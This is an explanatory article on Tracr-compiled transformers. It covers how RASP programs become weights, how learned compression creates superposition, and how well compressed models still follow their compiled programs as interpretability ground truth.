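# Making compiled transformers resemble trained networks: compression into superposition and training to known circuits

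## What is a compiled transformer, and how does it differ from a trained one?

A compiled transformer is a neural network whose weights a compiler has worked out from a readable program. It has the transformer architecture of today's language models, but nobody trains it. An ordinary transformer gets its weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data. The trained network may do its task well, but nobody has a description of the algorithm its weights carry out. A compiled transformer's algorithm is known from the start because someone wrote the program.

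Google DeepMind's compiler Tracr makes networks of this sort, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) explains why they are useful. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity. Researchers have many tools for this, but usually no known algorithm to compare a tool's explanation with. A compiled model provides one, though its weights look very little like the ones training produces.

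### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, word pieces or, in the small models here, single letters and numbers). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The residual stream at that position starts as this vector. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, a final matrix computes the answer from the stream.

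The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads working side by side. If $x$ is the matrix with one row per position, a head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_{QK} x^T)$$

and adds $A x W_{OV}$ to the stream. The matrix $W_{QK}$ scores every pair of positions. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, and where in the stream it puts the copy. The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which handles each position separately by computing $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of each kind and 12 heads in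 every attention layer.

### RASP

Tracr takes programs written in an earlier language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP so that every program in it respects the limits on how information can flow through a transformer. A RASP program manipulates sequences of the same length as the input. The built-in sequences are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which is 0, 1, 2 and so on.

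Elementwise operations change each entry of a sequence independently. On the input "hello", the expression `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. These operations correspond to MLPs.

Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. `select` compares each entry of one sequence with each entry of another and returns a table of true and false values, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each position it might draw on. `aggregate` then takes a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values at the selected positions. Suppose the first row selects only column one, the second selects nothing, and the third selects columns one and two. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 then gives 10, 0, 15.

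The empty second row is a problem when compiling the program into actual weights, because the softmax makes every head attend to something. Tracr therefore requires each input to begin with a beginning-of-sequence token, "bos", which a head can attend to when the program selects nothing.

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to predict how many heads and layers a transformer needs for a task. They left deriving concrete weights out of scope, and Tracr adds that step.

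### Compiling frac_prevs

The standard example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The comparison is "less than or equal", so the current token counts along with the earlier ones. Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

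1. It traces the program into a graph. `tokens` feeds `is_x`, `indices` feeds `prevs`, and both results feed `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each node of the graph can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. With a vocabulary of "x" and "y" and at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately into a component. `is_x` becomes an MLP that gives 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. The selector `prevs` becomes the $W_{QK}$ of an attention head, and the aggregation becomes the same head's $W_{OV}$.
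4. It assigns components to layers. The head needs the value of `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP. Tracr's models always start with an attention layer and alternate from there, so the MLP goes into the first MLP layer and the head into the second attention layer. That leaves the first attention layer and the second MLP layer with nothing to do.
5. It lays out the residual stream, giving every variable a block of dimensions that no other variable uses.
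6. It writes out the weight matrices in the form a standard transformer implementation expects.

The compiler stores each variable in its block in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single dimension and is stored as a magnitude. Here `is_x` has to be numerical because the head averages it. No step involves learning, and DeepMind notes in the code's documentation that the compiler computes the MLP weights directly, without gradient descent.

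For a vocabulary of a, b, c and x and up to five positions, the resulting stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: six for tokens (the four letters, "bos" and a padding token), five for positions, and one, named `one`, that is always 1 and supplies constants. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "bos x a c x" the stream ends up with these values at the four letters:

| Dimension | x | a | c | x | Written by |
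|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens: a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| tokens: b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| tokens: c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
| tokens: x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| tokens: bos | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| tokens: pad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| indices: 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| indices: 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| indices: 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
| indices: 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
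| indices: 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | input |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | first MLP layer |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | second attention layer |

The first attention layer adds nothing. The first MLP layer then writes `is_x`, which is 1, 0, 0, 1. In the second attention layer, the head at position "c" gives a score of 100 to each of the three letters up to and including "c", 50 to "bos", and 0 to the later "x". Softmax weights grow exponentially with the scores, so the weight on "bos" is negligible, about $e^{-50}$ relative to each of the three letters, which get 1/3 each. The head averages their `is_x` values of 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. The same arithmetic gives 1 at the first "x", 1/2 at "a", and 2/4 at the last "x". The second MLP layer adds nothing, so the model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

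### Circuits, interventions and superposition

Researchers describe the inside of a network with a handful of terms, and frac_prevs is small enough to illustrate most of them.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. In frac_prevs, it consists of one MLP and one attention head. In a trained model, researchers have to find the circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

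Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its output and checking how the model's answer changes. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on one input but replace the output of a chosen node (here an attention head or an MLP) with its output on another input. For example, they can run frac_prevs on "bos x a c x" but replace the first MLP layer's output with the one it produces on "bos a a a x". The variable `is_x` becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, and the model's answer changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The program predicts this change, so the intervention tests whether that MLP computes `is_x`. The same intervention on either of the idle layers does not change the answer.

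Ablation means replacing a node's output to see whether it matters. The replacement can come from another input, as above, or be zero or an average. Zero ablation of the first MLP layer makes frac_prevs output 0 everywhere, which is also the correct answer for a text with no "x" in it. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with its average over many inputs. If the four letters are equally common, that average is 1/4, and frac_prevs outputs 1/4 at every position. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of a trained network may depend on a node's typical output as a kind of constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

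Superposition lets a network represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is x", and networks seem to represent many features as directions in that space. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other in $n$ dimensions, so fitting in more features means letting some directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at about 0.31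 of its strength. This interference does little harm because the neighbours are rarely active at the same time.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as the letter "x" and the fourth position. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons. But a network can also have them without superposition, if its features are at right angles to one another but aren't aligned with the neurons.

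### What training produces instead

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Tracr models with trained networks. In a Tracr model, most weights and activations are zero, no features are in superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the available activations. Trained networks have dense weights, with small nonzero values nearly everywhere.

The zeros come from how Tracr lays out the stream. Each variable has its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, and keeps it through every layer even if only one layer ever uses it. In frac_prevs, the dimension for the answer is empty through the first two of the four layers, and there is a dimension for the letter "b" although the program never checks for "b". Lindner and colleagues list this as an inefficiency. Real models compress their representations more and probably use the same dimensions for several features.

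Compiled features also lie exactly along the coordinate axes, so anyone can read the table above directly from the activations. Trained models show some preference for particular axes, even though nothing in the arithmetic of the residual stream favours one set over another. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a space where there is no reason to expect the axes to be meaningful. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes the preference to Adam, the most common training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

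De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the preference in 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model with its most similar unit in another, then rotated one model's axes at random and matched again. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The drop was tiny but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best possible rotation also aligned the models much better than the original axes did. The axes of a trained model therefore carry only a little meaning, unlike those of a Tracr model, which carry all of it.

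Some layers in Tracr's models do nothing, because each program has to fit into a fixed alternation of attention and MLP layers. Half the layers in frac_prevs are like this. Tracr's models also leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling step that GPT-2 and most other transformers apply to the residual stream. Rescaling would make the stored value of one variable depend on the size of all the others.

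Compiled and trained transformers differ in their computation as well as their weights. A RASP head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and ignores the rest, while a trained head can divide its attention in any proportions. RASP programs return definite values, whereas language models return probabilities, and their circuits often contain parts that raise or lower the probability of a word. Trained circuits can also be redundant. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that take over copying the name only when the heads that normally do it are knocked out, and other heads that consistently push against the right answer. A compiled program contains such parts only if the programmer writes them in.

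Small transformers can plausibly learn RASP programs through training, at least on algorithmic tasks, although they are unlikely to encode them the way Tracr does. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had RASP programs. For counting how often each token occurs, the learned attention pattern closely resembled the program's. For sorting it did not, and the trained networks needed one layer fewer than the program, apparently because they exploited the small alphabet and counted tokens. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered simple programs when the network also handled inputs longer than those it had trained on.

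### Why the tidiness matters

The neatness of compiled models is useful for teaching, but it is a problem when researchers use them to test interpretability tools, because a tool can succeed by relying on regularities that trained networks lack. For example, a method that inspects one coordinate at a time will find every variable in frac_prevs, but that success is little evidence of how well it would work on a network with features in superposition.

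Tests on compiled and trained models can clearly favor opposite choices of method. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a tool that works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose removal barely changes the model's answer. The paper tested ACDC on two Tracr models, frac_prevs and a program that reverses lists, and scored how well it separated true connections from the rest (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). ACDC scored 1.000 on both when it replaced activations with zeros, but 0.679 and 0.200 when it used activations from other inputs.

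The order reversed on three circuits in trained language models. Using zeros lowered the score from 0.982 to 0.906 on completing Python documentation, from 0.853 to 0.701 on comparing years, and from 0.869 to 0.539 on the Mary-and-John task. With a different measure of the model's performance, zeros did slightly better on the year task but still worse on the other two. The reference circuits for the trained models are human reconstructions, and Conmy and colleagues warn that they are not fully reliable. Still, anyone choosing a setting from the Tracr models alone would have chosen zeros. Part of the reason may be that zero is the normal value of anything not in use in a compiled model, whereas in a trained model it can be a value that the network never produces.

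Lindner and colleagues ask researchers to treat tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, since such models will always be simpler than real ones and more likely to fit existing ideas about how transformers work. Failure on frac_prevs counts against a tool but is not quite decisive, because they concede that a method might depend on some property of real networks that compiled ones lack.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) still describes the lack of reliable ground truth as a bottleneck for the field, and questions whether findings from hand-made toy tasks carry over to models of natural language. Its remedy is to train language models whose internal units are interpretable by design. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies networks trained with most of their weights forced to zero, and contrasts them with Tracr models, whose clarity comes from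 the compiler rather than from training. Neither approach provides the exact program in advance, as compilation does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the known program by compiling RASP programs with Tracr, then translates the results into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones.

The easiest way to make a compiled model look less artificial is to rotate its residual stream. This means applying a rotation to everything that writes to the stream and undoing it in everything that reads from the stream. According to *ARO* (2026), this leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged if the input embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix share the same rotation. Each coordinate of frac_prevs's rotated stream would be a mixture of variables, and many zeros in the weights that read from or write to the stream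 would become nonzero. Lindner and colleagues mention rotation as a way to obscure the axis alignment.

But the rotation only hides that alignment. The 14 variables would still be at right angles to each other in 14 dimensions, the idle layers would still be idle, and anyone who guessed the rotation could undo it. Making features overlap requires squeezing the variables into fewer dimensions than there are variables, as Tracr's learned compression does. To give idle components ordinary-looking weights, one has to train a new network to follow the compiled circuit, as Gupta and colleagues did.

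## How does Tracr compress a compiled model into fewer dimensions?

Tracr compresses a compiled model by narrowing its residual stream while keeping the compiled layers unchanged. A single matrix $W$ maps between the stream and the layers, and training adjusts only $W$. The attention heads and MLPs already carry out the program, so the model only has to learn how to store the program's variables in fewer dimensions.

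Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models to make them more efficient and realistic, and to study superposition in transformers that carry out several steps. Earlier work had studied superposition in detail only in networks of one or two layers doing very simple tasks.

### One matrix for every layer

The compiled stream has $D$ dimensions, and the narrow stream has a smaller number, $d$. For frac_prevs, $D$ is 14. The matrix $W$ has $D$ rows and $d$ columns, so each variable of the compiled model has its own row. The row for `is_x` is the direction that represents `is_x` in the narrow stream.

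Whenever a layer writes to the stream, the model multiplies the layer's output by $W$, which turns $D$ numbers into $d$. Whenever a layer reads, the model multiplies the stream by the transpose $W^T$, which turns $d$ numbers back into $D$. With $d = 6$, frac_prevs runs like this:

1. The model looks up the 14 input values for each token and position and multiplies them by $W$. The stream now holds six numbers at each position.
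2. The first attention layer has nothing to do and adds nothing.
3. The first MLP layer gets 14 approximate values from $W^T$, computes `is_x` from them, and adds the result to the stream through $W$.
4. The head in the second attention layer also works on 14 approximate values. It averages `is_x` over the positions it selects and adds the answer through $W$.
5. The second MLP layer adds nothing, and the output step expands the stream one last time to read off `frac_prevs`.

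The approximation has a simple form. Every layer writes through the same $W$, and the stream only ever adds things up. So if $s$ is the row of 14 values that the layers have written so far, the narrow stream holds $sW$, and the next layer reads

$$s\,W W^T.$$

The compiler designed that layer to receive $s$ itself. The matrix $WW^T$ has a row and a column for each variable, and each entry is the dot product of two variables' directions. The diagonal entries show how strongly each variable is read back as itself, and the off-diagonal entries show how much one variable leaks into another. If the matrix had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, every layer would receive exactly $s$. That is impossible when $d$ is smaller than $D$, because $WW^T$ has rank at most $d$. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and $W$ is trained to keep the damage from it as small as possible.

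(The Tracr paper writes this table as $W^TW$. For a matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, that product would be only $d$ by $d$ and could not have an entry for every pair of variables. The notation probably comes from Elhage and colleagues, whose $W$ has the small dimension first. In the code's documentation, Lindner and colleagues describe the same kind of plot as the dot products between embedding vectors, which is $WW^T$ here.)

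### The loss and the training run

Training minimises the average over inputs $x$ of two errors added together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{\text{layer } i} \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the compiled model's final output and $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$. Hats mark the compressed model's versions. The output error is the mean squared error for programs with numerical answers, such as frac_prevs, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, for programs whose answers are categories.

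The output error alone would accept any $W$ that led to the right answers, even if the compressed model computed them differently from the compiled model. The layer error discourages such differences. If the first MLP layer of frac_prevs produces a poor `is_x`, the loss goes up even if the final fraction is right. But the layer error doesn't guarantee that the computation stays the same. On a sorting program, the compressed model got almost every answer right while apparently encoding one of the variables differently. Lindner and colleagues gave the two errors equal weight and found that other weightings led to similar results.

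They trained $W$ with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Each run had 300,000 steps, with 256 inputs per step, and took between one and four hours on two CPU cores, depending on the size of the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, fell steadily from 0.001 to 0.000001 over the first half of training. Training takes little compute because $W$ is small, with only 84 entries for frac_prevs at $d = 6$.

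Lindner and colleagues chose one shared matrix for simplicity. They mention that each layer could instead have its own matrix, that reading and writing could use different matrices, or that training could also adjust the layers' weights. This added freedom might produce a more realistic model, but the model could then depart from the program in more ways during training.

Sharing the matrix across layers also makes the compressed model less realistic. Each variable still has space reserved for it in every layer, as in the compiled model, so a direction cannot represent one variable in early layers and an unrelated one in later layers.

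### Three features in two dimensions

A small made-up example shows when variables can share space. Suppose a model has three features and a stream of two dimensions, and $W$ gives the features directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

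If only the first feature is active, the true values are (1, 0, 0) and a layer reads back (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two false readings are negative, so a threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero restores (1, 0, 0) exactly.

If the first two features are active together, the true values are (1, 1, 0), but the layer reads back (0.5, 0.5, −1). The threshold removes the −1 but leaves both active features at half strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the layer reads (0, 0, 0), the same as when none are active.

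All these errors occur because two dimensions can't hold three independent numbers, so some change in the features has to be invisible. With this $W$, the invisible change is adding the same amount to all three. That is a good thing to give up if the features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features.

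Features that never occur together can therefore share space with little interference. Compiled models have many such features, because only one of a categorical variable's dimensions is active at a time. A variable's three possible values would fit into the triangle without any confusion between them.

Tracr's compression, however, has no separate threshold. Reading from the stream is multiplication by $W^T$, so any cleaning up has to happen inside the frozen layers. An MLP has a threshold, but it applies to weighted sums of the variables, not to each variable individually.

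An attention head has only its softmax, which removes some errors and magnifies others. An error that adds the same amount to all of a position's scores doesn't affect the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Uneven errors can change the weights a lot. For example, the compiled head in frac_prevs gives every selected position a score of 100. If overlap lowers one of those scores by one percent, to 99, that position's weight falls to $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of the weight on each of the others, and the average comes out wrong. So the position indices can overlap only if the resulting errors are nearly equal across the positions that the head selects.

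### What happened to frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues trained $W$ for frac_prevs at a range of sizes. The compressed model did the task essentially as well as the 14-dimensional original when it had about six dimensions or more, but worse with fewer.

A suitable $W$ could store all 14 numbers in 12 dimensions without error, because two of them are predictable from the rest. The six token entries always add up to 1, which is also the value of the constant `one`, and the five index entries add up to 1 at every letter. Below 12 dimensions, $W$ may have to drop variables or let them interfere.

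Lindner and colleagues looked closely at the model with eight dimensions. Because the compiler had labelled every variable, they could see what had happened to each one:

- The letters a, b and c were gone. The program only asks whether a letter is "x", so telling the other letters apart does nothing for the answer.
- `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the calculation needs, mostly had dimensions of their own.
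- Other variables, including the position indices, had overlapping directions. Only one index is active at a time, so this is the situation in the triangle example.
- `is_x` and `tokens:x` shared part of their space.

The last of these need not cause errors, even though `is_x` and `tokens:x` are active together at every "x", which was the harmful case in the triangle. Once the first MLP layer has run, these two variables always agree. Suppose the direction for `is_x` has dot product $a$ with itself and $c$ with the direction for `tokens:x`. If we ignore the other variables, the head reads `is_x` as $a + c$ at every "x" and as 0 at every other letter, so it gets exactly the right value if training makes $a + c$ equal to 1. Before the MLP layer has run, `is_x` already reads as $c$ at an "x" when it should be 0, but no working component uses it that early.

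Elhage and colleagues found a related pattern in their toy models. Features that tended to occur together had directions at right angles when the model had enough dimensions, directions close together when it had fewer, and a single shared direction when it had fewer still. Lindner and colleagues consider the frac_prevs result a step beyond earlier work on superposition because the variables in a multi-step program depend on one another.

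They also compared the learned matrix with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to reduce dimensions. PCA keeps the directions along which the data varies most, whether or not the model uses them. Variance is a poor guide here because, if the four letters are equally common and independent of each other, the useless entry for "a" varies as much as the entry for "x". The answer, `frac_prevs`, varies less than either because it is an average. Over five positions, its variance is a little under half that of a letter entry.

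With eight dimensions each, the learned matrix kept the useful variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and discarded useless ones such as `tokens:a`, while PCA did not separate them this way. Lindner and colleagues compared the two overlap tables, not the accuracy of two working models, so the comparison shows what each method keeps but not how much worse a model compressed with PCA would perform.

### How much of this is superposition?

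A compiled stream contains a lot of waste, so a compressed model may have fewer dimensions mainly because compression removed the waste. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) on two other Tracr programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. They used the same kind of learned matrix but added a threshold at zero after each expansion, so that small interference could cancel out as it does in the triangle.

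They then estimated how many features each stream really carried. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

Ten directions with equal shares give $F = 10$, and uneven shares give a smaller $F$. Under this definition, a stream is in superposition only if $F$ is larger than its number of dimensions.

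The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model had about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks had the same counts. As compression reduced the reversal model's dimensions, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1 and stayed there. After that, each dimension removed also removed one effective feature, and eventually the model failed at the task. It never had more effective features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues think the likely reason is that most features in these tasks are active on every input, whereas superposition depends on features being inactive most of the time.

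This need not contradict the overlapping directions in frac_prevs, because the two groups count different things. Lindner and colleagues count the variables that the compiler named, which can outnumber the dimensions while carrying much of the same information. For example, the sum rules above make one index entry predictable from the others, so five overlapping indices need not represent five independent quantities. Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features from activity alone. They studied different programs, call their findings preliminary, and warn that the absolute counts depend on how the autoencoder is set up. Even so, their result is a reason for caution about using compressed Tracr models to test tools that untangle superposition, because the models may contain less superposition than their list of variables suggests.

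### What the frozen weights leave unchanged

So far $W$ has been a separate step between the stream and the layers, but one can instead multiply it into the layers' weights. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) describes doing this to get a model with fewer parameters. Baker wanted compressed models as training data for a network that takes a transformer's weights as input and predicts the program they implement.

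In the notation of the earlier section, with $h$ for the number of neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, the multiplication changes the weights as follows:

| Part of the model | Compiled weights | With $W$ multiplied in | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a head looks | $W_{QK}$ | $W^T W_{QK} W$ | $D \times D$ to $d \times d$ |
| What a head copies | $W_{OV}$ | $W^T W_{OV} W$ | $D \times D$ to $d \times d$ |
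| Into an MLP | $W_1$ | $W^T W_1$ | $D \times h$ to $d \times h$ |
| Out of an MLP | $W_2$ | $W_2 W$ | $h \times D$ to $h \times d$ |

Tracr likewise multiplies the input embedding by $W$ on the right and the output matrix by $W^T$ on the left. The resulting model computes exactly what the compressed model computed when $W$ was a separate step. How closely it matches the original compiled model depends on how well the training worked.

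The weights that connect working components to the stream become dense. For example, a neuron in the compiled model that reads only `tokens:x` has one nonzero incoming weight and 13 zeros. After the multiplication, its incoming weights are a multiple of the `tokens:x` row of $W$ and are usually all nonzero.

The variables also stop lining up with the coordinate axes. Rotating the narrow stream replaces $W$ with $WR$ for some rotation $R$. Since $(WR)(WR)^T = WW^T$, every layer still reads the same values, so the loss doesn't depend on the choice of axes. This is why Lindner and colleagues suggest compression as a more thorough remedy for axis alignment than rotating a compiled model.

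Compression changes the layers much less than it changes the residual stream. Each MLP keeps the same number of neurons, and each neuron receives an approximation of the weighted sum that the compiler gave it. The variables may overlap in the stream, but the neurons keep their separate compiled functions, so the method does not make them compute in superposition. The number of attention heads also stays the same, and each head's operation stays as simple as before, because multiplying a matrix by $W^T$ and $W$ can't raise its rank, which is the number of independent directions it acts on.

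If a layer's weights are all zero, they remain zero after compression, because multiplying them by $W$ gives zero. The two idle layers of frac_prevs therefore stay empty. Gupta and colleagues criticize compression for leaving the model's structure as it was, including components that are entirely zero. Anyone looking for the circuit in a compressed frac_prevs could rule out half the layers by checking for zeros, without running the model.

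This problem is likely to be common in compiled models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that Tracr assigns components to layers by rules of thumb and often produces more layers than the program needs. No choice of $W$ can remove the extra layers or make them useful.

Filling the empty components requires training the layers as well. Baker tried a version of this, starting from a randomly initialised transformer with the compressed model's architecture and training all its weights to reproduce the output of every layer of the compiled model. An idle layer then has to learn to output zero, which it can do with nonzero weights. But the compiler no longer supplies any of the weights, so only the loss pushes the new network to implement the program.

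## Does a compressed model still run the original program?

A compressed model may not run the original program in every detail. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a sorting program called `sort_unique`. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs differed noticeably from the compiled model's. The researchers traced the difference to one variable, `target_pos`, which the compressed model seemed to store in a different form.

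### How sort_unique works

The program sorts a sequence of numbers that has no duplicates, in four steps:

1. For each number, it selects all the smaller numbers in the sequence.
2. It counts them with an operation called `selector_width` and stores the count as `target_pos`. This is the position where the number belongs, with positions numbered from 0.
3. For each position, it selects the number whose `target_pos` matches.
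4. It copies that number to the position.

(The paper's code uses `<=` in the first step, but its text describes counting smaller elements. With positions numbered from 0, only `<` gives the right places.)

Attention heads compute averages, so the compiled model has to count indirectly. In the first attention layer, the head at each number attends equally to "bos" and to the $w$ smaller numbers. It copies a 1 from "bos" and a 0 from everything else, so the average is $1/(1+w)$. The first MLP layer converts this fraction into $w$ and writes it as a categorical (one-hot) variable. The second attention layer moves the numbers, and the second MLP layer does nothing.

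For the sequence 8, 3, 9, 1, 5, the model computes these values:

| Number | Fraction from the first head | `target_pos` as one-hot code | `target_pos` as a single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/5 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 |

The compiled model uses the one-hot code. The last column shows the alternative that Lindner and colleagues think the compressed model found.

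### Two codes for the same position

To compare the two models, Lindner and colleagues took the cosine similarity between their outputs at each layer. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ this is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average stayed around 0.8, even when the compressed model's accuracy was close to 100%. Plots of the average layer outputs showed where the models differed. The compiled model spread `target_pos` over its one-hot dimensions, while the compressed model used only one of them. Lindner and colleagues took this as a sign that it had switched to a numerical code.

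Both codes can support sorting. The second attention head has to score how well each number suits each position. With the one-hot code, position 2 gives a score of 1 to the number whose `target_pos` is 2, and 0 to the others. With a numerical code, the head could use the squared distance between a number's target $t$ and the position $i$:

$$-(t-i)^2 = 2it - t^2 - i^2.$$

Position 2 would then score 8, 3, 9, 1 and 5 as −1, −1, −4, −4 and 0, and would again pick the 5.

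A head can compute $2it$, because its scores multiply a quantity from one position by a quantity from another. It can leave out $i^2$, which is the same for every candidate. But $t$ alone is not enough, because without $t^2$ the score is linear in $t$ and highest at one end, so the head could find only the smallest or the largest number. The fraction $1/(1+t)$, which the first head has already written to the stream, is also nonlinear in $t$ and could take the place of $t^2$. The paper does not establish how the compressed model does this. Tracr could not have compiled such a version, since it supports attention only between one-hot variables.

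### How good is the evidence for a new code?

The evidence for a numerical code is weak, because neither measurement distinguishes a number that encodes position from a constant. When the model sorts five numbers, a numerical `target_pos` takes the values 0 to 4 and averages 2. If an MLP always wrote 2, its output would have the same average but carry no information about where each number belongs.

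Cosine similarity has the same weakness because it ignores vector length. Suppose the first MLP layer always writes some positive value in the dimension for position 2. Its similarity to the correct one-hot output is 1 for one of the five numbers and 0 for the other four, so it averages 0.2 whether or not the value varies. If the other three layers matched perfectly, the overall average would be 0.8. That equals the reported figure, but the paper doesn't report similarity for each layer, so the match could be a coincidence.

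The frozen MLP is another reason for doubt. It sorts its input into buckets and writes a fixed vector for each bucket. If it reads its input incorrectly, it seems more likely to output the vector for the wrong bucket, or the same vector every time, than a smoothly varying number. The second head would then have to get the positions from elsewhere, perhaps from the first head's fractions and the numbers themselves, and the model would have bypassed a step of the program.

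Cosine similarity alone cannot prove whether the computation has changed. If the correct output is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the compressed model produces (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), the similarity is only 0.8, even though the largest entry is still in the right place. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.995, but a later layer might depend on the small entry missing from the second.

### Same algorithm or a different one?

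If the compressed model uses a numerical `target_pos`, whether it still runs the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. A RASP program defines the value of `target_pos` but not how to store it. Tracr specifies the storage format, which is a one-hot code by default. A model with a numerical code could therefore follow the RASP program but not Tracr's more detailed version of it.

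*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes this dependence precise. In its framework, an algorithm describes a network if two conditions hold. First, some translation must map the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. Second, changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

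One has to choose the variables in advance. Otherwise one could pick only the input and output, and any two networks that gave the same answers would count as running the same algorithm. If the variables for sort_unique are the positions, both codes can meet the first condition, because an observer can work out the position from either one. This choice seems more natural for asking whether the program survives, but testing a tool against the compiler's labels requires the stricter version, in which each label still refers to the right dimension.

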